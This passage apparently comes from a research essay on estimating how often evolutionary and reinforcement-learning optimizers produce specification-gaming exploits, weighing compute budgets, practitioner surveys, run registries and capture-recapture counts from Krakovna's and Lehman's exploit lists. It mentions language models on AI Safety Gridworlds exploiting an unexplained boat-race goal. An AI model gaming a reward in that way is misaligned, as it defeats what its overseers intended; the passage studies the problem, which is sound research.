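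Testing seven optimizers with 740 runs each would take 5,180 runs. If every run took 4,000 processor-hours, as the Atari runs of Chrabaszcz and colleagues did, the total would be about 21 million processor-hours, or 28 times what the fuzzing study used. The environments would therefore have to be much smaller than Atari games. The multiplication task, which used a network of only about 100,000 parameters, shows that small environments can still be informative.

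### Cheaper options

A team could train other optimizers in a dozen environments from well-known exploit anecdotes, but this would bias the comparison against whichever optimizer produced the original exploits. Changing the learner can also change the task. When Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on the 2017 AI Safety Gridworlds, they deliberately didn't explain the goal. In the boat race, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score, which measures the intended behavior, from about −9 to 22. So some of the apparent exploiting probably happened because a model hadn't been told the goal.

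Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying practitioners of digital evolution about how often their experiments surprise them. They noted that the answers would depend on self-reports, and that checking these against physiological signals of surprise would be expensive. To compare optimizers, the survey would also have to include reinforcement learning researchers and ask about exploits instead of surprises. Asking whether an exploit occurred in respondents' last completed project would be better than asking whether they have ever seen one, because almost anyone who has done hundreds of runs will say yes to the latter. The answers would also give the fraction of projects with a reported exploit.

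Researchers who have found an exploit are more likely to answer a survey about exploits. Suppose that 10 percent of 1,000 researchers found one in their last project. If 60 percent of them reply, compared with 30 percent of the others, the survey will show a rate of about 18 percent. Surveys also miss exploits that nobody noticed.

Laboratories could agree to log every training run in a registry before it starts and record the outcome later. This would supply the missing number of runs, and auditors could examine a random sample from each field with the same methods to address differences in how closely researchers watch. But evolutionary and policy-gradient researchers would still be using different simulators for different tasks, so the registry would show how often exploits occur in each field without isolating the effect of the optimizer. The laboratories that volunteered might also be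 unusually careful.

**Overlap between lists.** Epidemiologists estimate unreported cases by checking how many appear in two separate records. If list A has $N_A$ cases, list B has $N_B$ and $N_{AB}$ are in both, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{N_A \times N_B}{N_{AB}} .$$

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* used this formula. The formula works if B is a fair sample of all cases, because the share of B that also appears in A then shows how complete A is.

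The formula assumes that appearing in one list doesn't change the chance of appearing in the other. This is clearly false for the exploit collections, because Krakovna copied much of the Lehman paper into her list. The paper has about 20 exploits, Krakovna's list has 25 evolutionary entries, and 16 are in both, so the formula gives a total of 31. The two lists already contain 29 different exploits, so only two would be missing, which is implausibly few.

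Removing the entries that reached Krakovna through the paper leaves 11 evolutionary entries. Two of those are among the paper's 20 exploits, which gives an estimated total of $20 \times 11/2 = 110$. But six of the entries that cite the paper also credit someone else, and if they would have reached her anyway, the estimate is about 43. Counting Thompson's circuit as one of the paper's exploits changes the 110 to 77. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on guesses about how each story spread.

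Researchers can't test whether lists are independent with only two of them, as *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. *AI Finds A Way* could be the third, but Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to write both it and the 2018 collection, so the two may not be independent. Even with three independent lists, the estimate would miss exploits that nobody noticed or mentioned, since these can't appear in any list. Researchers would also have to divide the estimated number of exploits by the number of runs to get a rate.
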